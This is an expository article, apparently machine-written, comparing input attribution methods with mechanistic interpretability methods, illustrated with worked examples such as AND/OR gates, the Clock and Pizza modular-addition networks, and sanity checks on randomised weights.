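# When input attribution and mechanistic analysis give conflicting explanations of the same model

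## What each kind of explanation measures

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as an image, a sentence or a row of a table, and passes it through layers of simple arithmetic. It returns numbers, such as a score for each class of object or for each word that could come next. The arithmetic contains many constants, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, so people who want to know why a network gave a particular output have to work it out afterwards. The field that attempts this is called interpretability.

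Input attribution scores how much each part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a table column, contributed to one output. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain which internal components compute an output and how, and researchers test these explanations by changing the components. This work depends entirely on being able to read the intermediate numbers in the network's calculation (activations), overwrite them, and let the calculation continue. Anyone with a copy of the network can do this, but input attribution makes little use of that access. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats the two as separate branches of the field. When researchers apply both to the same model, the explanations sometimes seem to conflict. For example, a word may score high when no component that handles it seems to matter, or score low when such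 a component does seem to matter. Whether the explanations contradict each other depends on what each method measures.

Much of the current work concerns transformers, the networks behind language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and updates these lists layer by layer. Attention heads move information from one token position to another. Blocks called MLPs, which consist of neurons, process each position separately. After the last layer, the network produces a logit, or raw score, for every possible next token. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

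Every method below also needs a target quantity, the single number it explains. For an image classifier, this is usually a class score. For a language model, it is often a logit difference, the logit of one answer minus that of a rival. The choice of target affects the result. When Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated images to maximise one class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, they used the raw score because a class's probability also rises when the scores of the other classes fall.

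### Scores for the parts of an input

The oldest score of this kind for deep networks is the gradient. Write F for the target quantity and xᵢ for one part of the input. Then

saliencyᵢ = |∂F/∂xᵢ|

with the derivative taken at the actual input. A large value marks a pixel where a small change would move the class score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues computed the derivatives for all pixels in one backward pass through the network and drew the result as a saliency map. Plain saliency has no baseline, meaning no reference value that stands for a part being absent. It measures sensitivity at a point, and the absolute value discards whether the pixel pushed the score up or down.

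Multiplying by the input gives input times gradient:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, interpret this product as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero. Its baseline is therefore zero, and for any baseline x′ the formula is (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ. The estimate extends the slope at the input in a straight line to the baseline, so it is inaccurate when the function bends in between.

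The gradient and input times gradient can both give a score of zero to an input that determines the entire output. An example is F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so both scores are zero, even though the move from 0 to 2 is responsible for the entire output. This problem is called saturation. Shrikumar and colleagues found a similar failure in a network they trained on DNA sequences, where the positive class required the patterns GATA and CAGATG to appear together. On the sequence they display, input times gradient missed GATA altogether. Their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with a reference level, identified both patterns. One sequence is weak evidence, although the correct answer was known in advance.

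Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, deals with saturation by averaging the slope along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). In the saturation example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral. The method satisfies completeness, which means the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the change in output between baseline and input. Saliency and input times gradient do not guarantee this.

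Completeness guarantees that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline, which someone has to choose. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for vision models and an all-zero embedding for text, and advise checking that the baseline's output is close to zero. For language models, Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, also lists padding tokens, average embeddings and random text, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically. With a black baseline, for example, a pixel that is already black has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so the formula gives it no credit even if the network identifies crows by their blackness.

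Integrated gradients also has a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. They require that two networks which give the same output for every input receive the same scores, however differently they are built. They consider this desirable because training can arrive at either of two equivalent sets of weights for accidental reasons. This matters for conflicts with mechanistic work because the scores contain no information about which set of weights the network has.

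Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint cost or gain among players. For a model, the players are the input features. One begins with all features absent, switches them on one at a time, records how much each one changes the output when it arrives, and averages over all possible orders. With v(S) for the output when only the features in a set S are present, and n features in all,

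φᵢ = Σ over S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

These scores also satisfy completeness. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the widely used SHAP method on them and proved that no other additive scoring rule meets three conditions they set, including completeness, which they call local accuracy. Computing the scores exactly requires evaluating every subset of features, so practical versions sample or approximate.

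The uniqueness proof takes v as given, but v has to specify what a network would output with some features absent, and most networks need a complete input to run. Lundberg and Lee use the expected output given the values of the features that are present, so their scores start from the average prediction. Baseline Shapley, a simpler alternative, replaces absent features with fixed baseline values. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) compared the two on a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten input columns. Baseline Shapley gave the seven unused columns zero. The expected-value version, computed from the training data, gave them credit because knowing an unused column's value shifts the expected values of columns the model does use. A nonzero score from this version therefore does not show that the model uses that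 column.

Even with the same baseline, Shapley values and integrated gradients can differ. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from baseline to input. Baseline Shapley gives each input 0.5, because the minimum rises from 0 to 1 only when the second input is added, and each input is second in half of the orderings. Both sets of scores are complete, since each sums to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one method over the other somewhat subjective, which seems right.

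Some input attribution methods use neither gradients nor averages over feature orderings. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes occlusion, in which researchers cover part of an image, run the classifier again and record the change in output. Occlusion is an experiment on the input, and it is the input attribution method most similar to the experiments mechanistic researchers run on a model's components.

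*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys such methods and concludes that none is free of assumptions. It cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction fell below 0.5. Input attribution methods therefore disagree with each other, and a conflict between attribution and mechanistic analysis may apply only to the particular attribution method used.

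### Changing what happens inside

In ablation, the simplest mechanistic experiment, the researcher replaces the activation of a component (a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer) with a neutral value and measures the change in the target quantity. The neutral value serves the same purpose as the baseline in input attribution and is no easier to choose. Zero is common, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. The component's average over a dataset is slightly more principled. Either value can put the network in a state that no real input produces.

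Activation patching avoids much of that problem by taking the replacement from a real run. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one component with its saved Louvre value. If the logit for "Paris" now rises against the logit for "Rome", that component carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions. The experiment is blind to everything the two prompts share, such as the fact that both are English sentences about a location. If M is the target quantity, a the component's original activation and a′ the one copied in, the effect is

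Δ = M(a′) − M(a)

with everything upstream of the component left alone and everything downstream recomputed.

Patching can run in two directions, which test different things. Noising tests whether a component is necessary by copying its activation from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt and checking whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising tests whether the component is sufficient by copying its clean activation into a corrupted run and checking whether the behaviour returns.

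Steering pushes a network's activity in a chosen direction instead of restoring or removing it. The researcher takes a vector v that seems to stand for some property, say truthfulness, and adds a multiple of it to the activity h, giving h + c·v, without changing the weights. If the output shifts as expected, the direction can influence the behaviour. This doesn't show that the network uses the direction on ordinary inputs, because a large enough push in any of many directions will change the output.

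Individual effects feed into larger claims about circuits. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that supposedly carries out a behaviour. The search procedure in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) starts at the output, patches each incoming connection, keeps those that matter, and repeats the step for the components at their other ends. To check the result, researchers patch everything outside the circuit at once and see how much of the behaviour survives. A common measure is

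faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m is the logit difference with only the circuit intact, with nothing intact, and with the full model intact. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full logit difference. The value can also exceed 1, when the patched components had been working against the answer. More generally, faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, as opposed to how convincing it looks. High faithfulness on this measure does not make a circuit the smallest possible one, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results hold only for the kinds of prompts tested.

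Choosing the components is a problem of its own, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are one response. An SAE is a second network, trained to rewrite an activation vector h as a sum of a few terms out of a very large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

The dᵢ are fixed directions, b is a constant vector, and the fᵢ are strengths, nearly all of them zero for any one input. Researchers look at which inputs activate a feature and label it accordingly, for example "plural noun". They can ablate or patch features like any other component. The sum leaves some of h unexplained, and this remainder, the error term, can also affect the output. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives the error term its own attribution score.

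### One formula on both sides

Activation patching needs a separate run of the network for each component, and a large model can have billions of candidates. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

Δ̂ = (a′ − a) × ∂M/∂a

For a component with many activations, the method sums the products. According to *AtP* (2024), two forward passes and one backward pass cover every component for a given pair of prompts. The formula is input times gradient with a baseline, but it uses an activation instead of a pixel and the activation from the other prompt as the baseline. The sign may differ, depending on the direction of the patch. Arora and colleagues write that mechanistic researchers "rediscovered and renamed" the older method.

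Attribution patching inherits the saturation problem, since a component with a near-zero gradient gets a near-zero score whatever its true effect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the usual remedy of averaging gradients along the line between the two inputs, as integrated gradients does. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea to internal features, with ten steps and a baseline of zero. The integral for an internal component needs some care, because the component's activity may not move in a straight line even when the input does. Arora and colleagues call one common version technically incorrect for this reason, but found that it agrees closely with the correct one on a standard benchmark.

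Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that methods for scoring input features, training examples and internal components differ mainly in perspective. They find that all three groups include methods based on perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. For example, occlusion of inputs corresponds to patching of components, SHAP to Neuron Shapley, and input times gradient to attribution patching. The two main distinctions among methods for inputs and components are what they score and whether they intervene to obtain the score.

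| | Computed from gradients | Measured by making a change and rerunning |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the input | Saliency, input times gradient, integrated gradients | Occlusion, baseline Shapley values |
| Internal components | Attribution patching, integrated gradients on activations | Ablation, activation patching, steering |

The table also shows why the labels mislead. A ranking of attention heads from attribution patching looks mechanistic, but the method only estimates the effect of changing each head, so the ranking is a list of candidates to test. Occlusion does intervene, but only on the input, so it doesn't show what happens inside the network.

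Zhang and colleagues note an opposing view that the fields developed separately for good reasons and that each has its own points of comparison, such as model pruning for component scores. Their unification holds up well as a claim about techniques. It is less informative about what the scores can support, because implementation invariance has no counterpart for components. A score for an attention head describes one particular implementation.

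### AND and OR, worked in full

The smallest useful example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are 0 or 1 in practice but can take values in between so that gradients exist. Let AND be x₁·x₂ and OR be x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂. Both functions go from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1). The two inputs are interchangeable in each function, so they receive the same score.

| Score for either input | AND | OR |
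|---|---|---|
| Gradient at (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Input times gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fall in output when one input is removed from (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Rise in output when one input is added to (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |

At the input, the gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂ = 1 for AND and 1 − x₂ = 0 for OR. Along the straight line from the baseline both inputs equal α, so integrated gradients averages α for AND and 1 − α for OR, and both averages are 0.5. The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. For AND the first input added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, and for OR these contributions are reversed. Each input comes first in one order and second in the other, so its average is 0.5 in both cases.

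Every number in the table is correct. Removing an input shows that AND needs both inputs and OR needs only one. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the output of 1 between the two inputs, which have equal roles, so each gets 0.5. Removal effects are not shares of a total, so they can sum to 2 for AND and 0 for OR.

With two inputs, the Shapley value is exactly the average of the last two rows. It therefore combines a test of necessity with a test of sufficiency, and the result is the same for functions that behave in opposite ways. Arora and colleagues cite a general result of this kind by Bilodeau and colleagues, who show that attribution methods that are both complete and linear (the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores) can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes in its input. Completeness constrains what the scores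 add up to, but does not predict what happens when something is removed.

The same logic applies inside a network. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a component C that computes either A AND B or A OR B from two earlier components, A and B. Noising identifies both A and B in the AND case and neither in the OR case, while denoising does the opposite. OR arrangements occur in language models, where backup heads take over when a researcher ablates the head that normally does the job (self-repair).

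Two networks can have identical input scores but different mechanisms. In a variation on the example, one network computes OR through a unit p = x₁·x₂ and outputs x₁ + x₂ − p. Another uses a unit q = (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) and outputs 1 − q. The outputs agree for every input, so at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input a score of 0.5 in both networks. Replacing p with its baseline value raises the first network's output from 1 to 2, while replacing q with its baseline value lowers the second network's output from 1 to 0. Ablating q to zero instead changes nothing, because q is already zero at (1, 1), so the measured effect of q depends on which replacement value the researcher chooses.

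### Three kinds of conflict

Often the two explanations measure different things. If an analyst reports that an input to OR has a score of 0.5 and a colleague reports that removing it has no effect, both are right. The analyst would be wrong to conclude from the score that removing the input would change the output, and the colleague would be wrong to conclude that the network doesn't use the input. Zhang and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which feature scores don't show that a model relies on a sensitive attribute, while component analysis finds neurons that encode biased patterns. Both findings can be true, since a network may encode something that does not affect the prediction in question. Before calling two explanations contradictory, one has to check that they concern the same target quantity, inputs and comparison, since a difference in baselines alone can make two sound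 results look incompatible.

In other cases, one of the methods is wrong. Showing this requires two methods that estimate or measure the same quantity. For example, attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect that activation patching measures. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reported an early test on circuit connections that found only a weak match between the two (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as the true effects. The gradient method may still give a useful ranking, but where its estimate differs from the patching effect, the estimate is the one to discard.

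Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, worked out where most of this error comes from. With δ for the change in activation, a′ − a, the true effect is

Δ = ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder

where ∇M is the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the target quantity curves as the activation changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. One might expect the missing curvature to come from the patched neuron itself, and earlier repairs assumed as much. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network downstream was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own, with almost no correlation between the two (r = 0.04). Corrections based on the neuron alone produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Their remedy is to compute the second term directly and compare its size with the first. A ratio near 1 warns that the error may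 be as large as the estimate. A version that splits the patch into five steps cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. So a wrong score of this kind is detectable, and partly repairable, without running every patch.

Finally, both explanations can be correct and still miss an important difference between two functions. A majority vote over three inputs outputs 1 when at least two of them are 1, while an OR outputs 1 when at least one is. Again with an input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros, integrated gradients and Shapley values give every input ⅓ in both functions, and removing any single input changes neither output. But removing any two inputs together changes the majority vote's output to 0, while the OR still outputs 1.

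Adding a single input to the baseline would also distinguish the two functions, since it raises the OR to 1 and leaves the majority vote at 0. An analyst who only removes inputs one at a time sees neither difference. Arora and colleagues note that a complete causal account of n components requires 2ⁿ runs of the network, one for each subset. That is eight runs for three inputs and about 10³⁰ for a model with a hundred attention heads. In practice, researchers test only the few combinations relevant to their hypothesis.

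## Modular addition: one task solved by two different algorithms

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, the modulus. A clock face has modulus 12, so six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, because 8 + 6 = 14 and 14 divided by 12 leaves 2. Researchers like the task because the right answer is always known and there are few enough inputs to check them all. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on it with p = 59, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of numbers.

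"The Clock and the Pizza" reported that networks with perfect accuracy on modular addition could reach their answers by different procedures. A network with ordinary attention used the Clock, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described. A network with attention fixed at a constant value used a new procedure, the Pizza. The two networks make a good test case because explanations of how they work ought to differ.

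### Two ways to add on a circle

Both procedures start by placing the numbers around a circle. The embedding of a number a contains the point

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p

where the whole number k sets the step from one number to the next. With p = 12 and k = 1 the step is 30°, so 8 sits at 240° and 6 at 180°.

The Clock adds the angles. 240° + 180° = 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. A network has no built-in operation for adding angles, but it can get the same result from trigonometric identities such as

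cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

These require multiplying a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other, and attention can supply the multiplication. The network then compares the resulting point with the position of every candidate answer c, which gives the logit

Q_clock = cos w(a + b − c)

For 8 + 6, candidate 2 gets cos 0° = 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the circle, gets −1.

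The Pizza takes the midpoint of the two points instead. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies inside the circle in the direction 210°, at a distance of 0.87 from the centre. Since 210° is half of 420°, doubling it gives the right answer. Other pairs that sum to 2 have midpoints on the same line through the centre. For 0 and 2 the direction is 30°, for 5 and 9 it is 210°, and both double to 60°. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. Doubling the angle does not require multiplying the inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values. The logit becomes

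Q_pizza = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The correct answer therefore gets a logit of 1 for 1 + 1, 0.87 for 8 + 6 and only 0.5 for 5 + 9. For 8 + 2, the two points are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and every candidate answer gets a logit of 0.

With an odd modulus such as 59, no pair is exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite and produce weak logits. The trained network compensates by using several circles with different values of k, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only some of the Pizza network's circles, its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. The Clock network still had 100% accuracy with three.

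The evidence that the constant-attention network did not use the Clock algorithm is fairly direct. On each isolated circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the network's logits, and the Clock formula for about 75%. The researchers also varied attention strength continuously between the two designs. Networks switched from Pizza to Clock as attention grew stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch.

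### Identical outputs, identical scores

Implementation invariance, the axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues impose on attribution methods, has a compact form. With A(F, x, x′) for the scores of input x in network F against baseline x′:

if F(z) = G(z) for every z, then A(F, x, x′) = A(G, x, x′)

The scores therefore cannot distinguish F from G, even if F multiplies where G averages. Collecting scores for more inputs or baselines doesn't help, because the equality holds for all of them.

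Sundararajan and colleagues give a small pair of this kind:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two functions are equal everywhere and differ only in where they subtract the 1. At the input (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), both output 1, and integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5 in both. DeepLIFT gives the same scores for f but 2 and −1 for g, because it assigns credit one internal unit at a time and the units differ. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect. The difference is informative to someone who wants to know the mechanism, but it is hard to use because the scores 2 and −1 don't indicate an earlier subtraction. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SHAP and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, also satisfy the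 axiom. The limitation therefore applies to most of the popular methods. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed the axiom, acknowledge that they did not address "the logic employed by the network".

The Clock and Pizza networks agree on every answer, but their logits differ by the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so their scores can differ without violating the axiom. Gradients help to distinguish the two networks. In the Pizza formula, the two embeddings matter only through their midpoint, so a logit has the same gradient with respect to each. In the Clock formula, each gradient depends on the other number's position. For 8 + 6 and candidate 2, the gradients point towards 240° and 180°, so their cosine similarity is 0.5. Zhong and colleagues averaged this similarity over 100 random combinations of inputs and candidate answers, and got 99.37% for the Pizza network and 33.36% for the Clock network.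 An exact Clock would average zero over all pairs, so the trained one differed somewhat from the ideal.

Ordinary input attribution would probably have missed the difference between the Clock and the Pizza, because it reduces each embedding's gradient to a single score. In both idealised formulas, the gradients for the two numbers have equal length, so saliency scores based on length are the same for both numbers. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each number half of the correct logit. For 8 + 6, that is 0.5 each in the Clock and 0.43 each in the Pizza, a difference that can be seen from the logits alone.

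Zhong and colleagues' other measure uses only the logits. It compares how much the correct logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b to how much it varies across all pairs. A low value means that a − b accounts for most of the variation, as the Pizza formula predicts. The Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. Outputs alone were therefore enough to tell these two networks apart, but only after the researchers had worked out what pattern to look for.

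*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) later disputed that the two networks use different algorithms, describing both as versions of one template. In this template, each neuron responds to a band of neighbouring answers on some circle, and the correct answer is the one that lies in the bands on all the circles. This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

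Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then downloaded the original Clock and Pizza networks and examined the values entering their neurons. In both networks, these values formed the filled disc that midpoints produce, rather than the ring expected from an exact Clock, and two dimensions covered more than 99% of the variance. In further networks, neither of the earlier measures always distinguished the two designs. The new measurements still show a clear difference of degree. On a standard measure of distance between distributions, the two designs were 0.78 apart in gradient similarity, closer than any other pair of architectures tested (0.97 to 1.35). *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still cites the Clock and the Pizza as separate solutions.

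Whether this is one algorithm or two depends on the level of description. McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph, which a programmer can write with a linked list or a queue. A mechanistic explanation should therefore state its level of description, or two correct explanations will seem to conflict. The argument from implementation invariance holds either way, because f and g above clearly have different wiring.

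### What a complete score leaves open

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that many popular attribution methods cannot guarantee scores that describe a network's outputs well, even when the scores depend only on those outputs.

Their question is how the output behaves when one feature moves a little, by at most δ, from its value in a given input. A user has two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, and has to decide between them using only the attribution scores. Specificity is the probability of deciding correctly when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the same probability for the second. Both refer to the worst case among the models that fit the hypothesis. Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, and any other way of guessing blindly also gives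 a sum of 1. The theorem is that, under certain assumptions,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing.

The method must be complete. It must also be linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions. The baseline must put some weight on values of the feature outside the small range in question. The class of possible models must include functions that follow either hypothesis near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of modest size satisfy this last condition, but linear models do not, and the usual attribution methods give the right answer for them.

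The proof uses models that depend on one feature. Completeness and linearity require that feature's score to equal the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline. The function's behaviour near the input does not determine its output further away, so changing the function far from the input can give the score any desired value. For example, suppose the input is x = 1, the baseline is 0, and the range around the input is 0.5 on either side. One model is f(x) = x. Another rises as 3x up to x = 0.5 and then falls as 2 − x. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so the feature scores 1 in both. But moving x from 1 to 1.2 raises the first model's output to 1.2 and lowers the second's to 0.8.

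The plain gradient gets this example right, with values of 1 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient is always enough to determine whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the range is small enough. This is a reversal, since researchers introduced complete methods partly to fix the gradient's flaws. The gradient still fails for larger changes to the input, as saturation shows.

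Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether SHAP misleads on the networks people actually train, which a worst-case theorem does not show. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test examples per network, they computed how the output changed when a feature changed. They then tested whether the attribution scores predicted if raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and if the output depended noticeably on the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model around the input, did much better on some of the tables. On images every method was near chance, which may partly reflect the decision to treat each pixel as a separate feature.

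People do use the scores to answer these questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival measure. A value near zero does not show this, because effects in different parts of the range can cancel.

Their paper also shows that running the model repeatedly can answer a precisely stated question. To test whether the output depends on a feature, one samples values within the range, runs the model on each and checks whether the output changes. If there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, enough samples bring both specificity and sensitivity as close to 1 as desired. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. In their example, a watermark covers ten pixels and the question is whether changing them by 5% moves the output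 by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs detect a real effect over 90% of the time and never report a false one. For modular addition with p = 59, running the model on all 3,481 inputs answers any question about its answers or logits. But no number of runs can distinguish f from g.

### Many explanations of one small network

Input attribution can give the same explanation for networks that work differently. Mechanistic methods can tell f from g, but several different mechanistic explanations can pass the usual tests on the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how often this happens, using networks small enough for them to list the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

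They first searched for circuits by listing every possible set of neurons and connections and running each set as its own network, with everything else removed. Of these circuits, 85 still computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fitted the recorded activations, and found 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, from an algorithm to its location. XOR can be computed as (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), or as (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A). For each algorithm, they searched for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. To test a candidate location, they applied activation patching to its neurons, made the matching change in the algorithm, and checked that the outputs agreed. They found 159 locations that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

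As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The larger counts are underestimates because the researchers had to skip the denser circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

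There are so many explanations partly because the tests are lenient. Running a circuit on its own shows that it is sufficient, but not what the discarded parts were doing in the full network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example, an OR of two internal nodes that each copy the input. Both one-node circuits pass, and preferring the smallest circuit does not decide between them. In the full network, switching off either node has no effect, which only the explanation that includes both nodes predicts. Stricter interventions do not fully solve the problem, since the 159 locations had already passed interventions on their neurons. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to justify the parts it leaves out.

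They also consider the reply that a unique explanation may not be necessary. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but predict the same motions. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. The reply is reasonable when the competing explanations agree on every prediction that matters for the purpose. It is weaker when someone plans to remove or monitor a particular component, because explanations that place the same algorithm in different neurons would lead them to different targets. Several circuits can also fit one behaviour in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that its alternative circuits were interchangeable, while *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its alternatives were not.

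A more modest aim is to establish whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying it. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make variants of each network that keep its algorithm but change other parts. They then check whether internal activity is as similar between the two networks as it is among one network's own variants. They tested this on hand-built transformers that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two looked for duplicates by counting. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflects how closely related two algorithms are. Such a score would be useful in the debate over the Clock and the Pizza, which is largely about how different two procedures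 must be to count as separate algorithms. For trained language models, Sun and Toneva produce the variants by altering components outside a known circuit, so the comparison depends on how accurately that circuit was identified.

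## Networks with random weights: a check both kinds of explanation can fail

Replacing a network's weights with random numbers erases everything the network learned, so an explanation of what it learned should change too. Researchers call such a test a sanity check because any valid explanation has to pass it. The comparison is cruder than one between two trained networks, but it doesn't require knowing how the networks work to judge whether their explanations should differ.

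In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran two checks of this kind on input attribution methods for images, and several popular methods did badly. Later researchers applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders, and some of the standard evidence for sparse autoencoders also did badly.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

For the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a classifier trained on the large ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They randomised its weights in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back to the input. After each stage they recomputed the map for the same image and compared it with the original. They also tried randomising each layer on its own, and repeated the test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing.

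The label test changes the training data instead of the weights. The researchers shuffled the labels of the digit and clothing images, then trained a network until it got more than 95% of the training set right. The network can only do this by memorising, and it does no better than guessing on new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The methods included the gradient, SmoothGrad, input times gradient and integrated gradients, along with three specific to image networks. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass. GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer, where each filter produces a coarse map of where it responds. It weights each map by its average gradient, adds the maps up and keeps the positive part. Guided GradCAM multiplies the results of the other two.

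Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by ranking the pixels by score and computing the correlation between the rankings, once with signed scores and once with absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images, and the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of edges.

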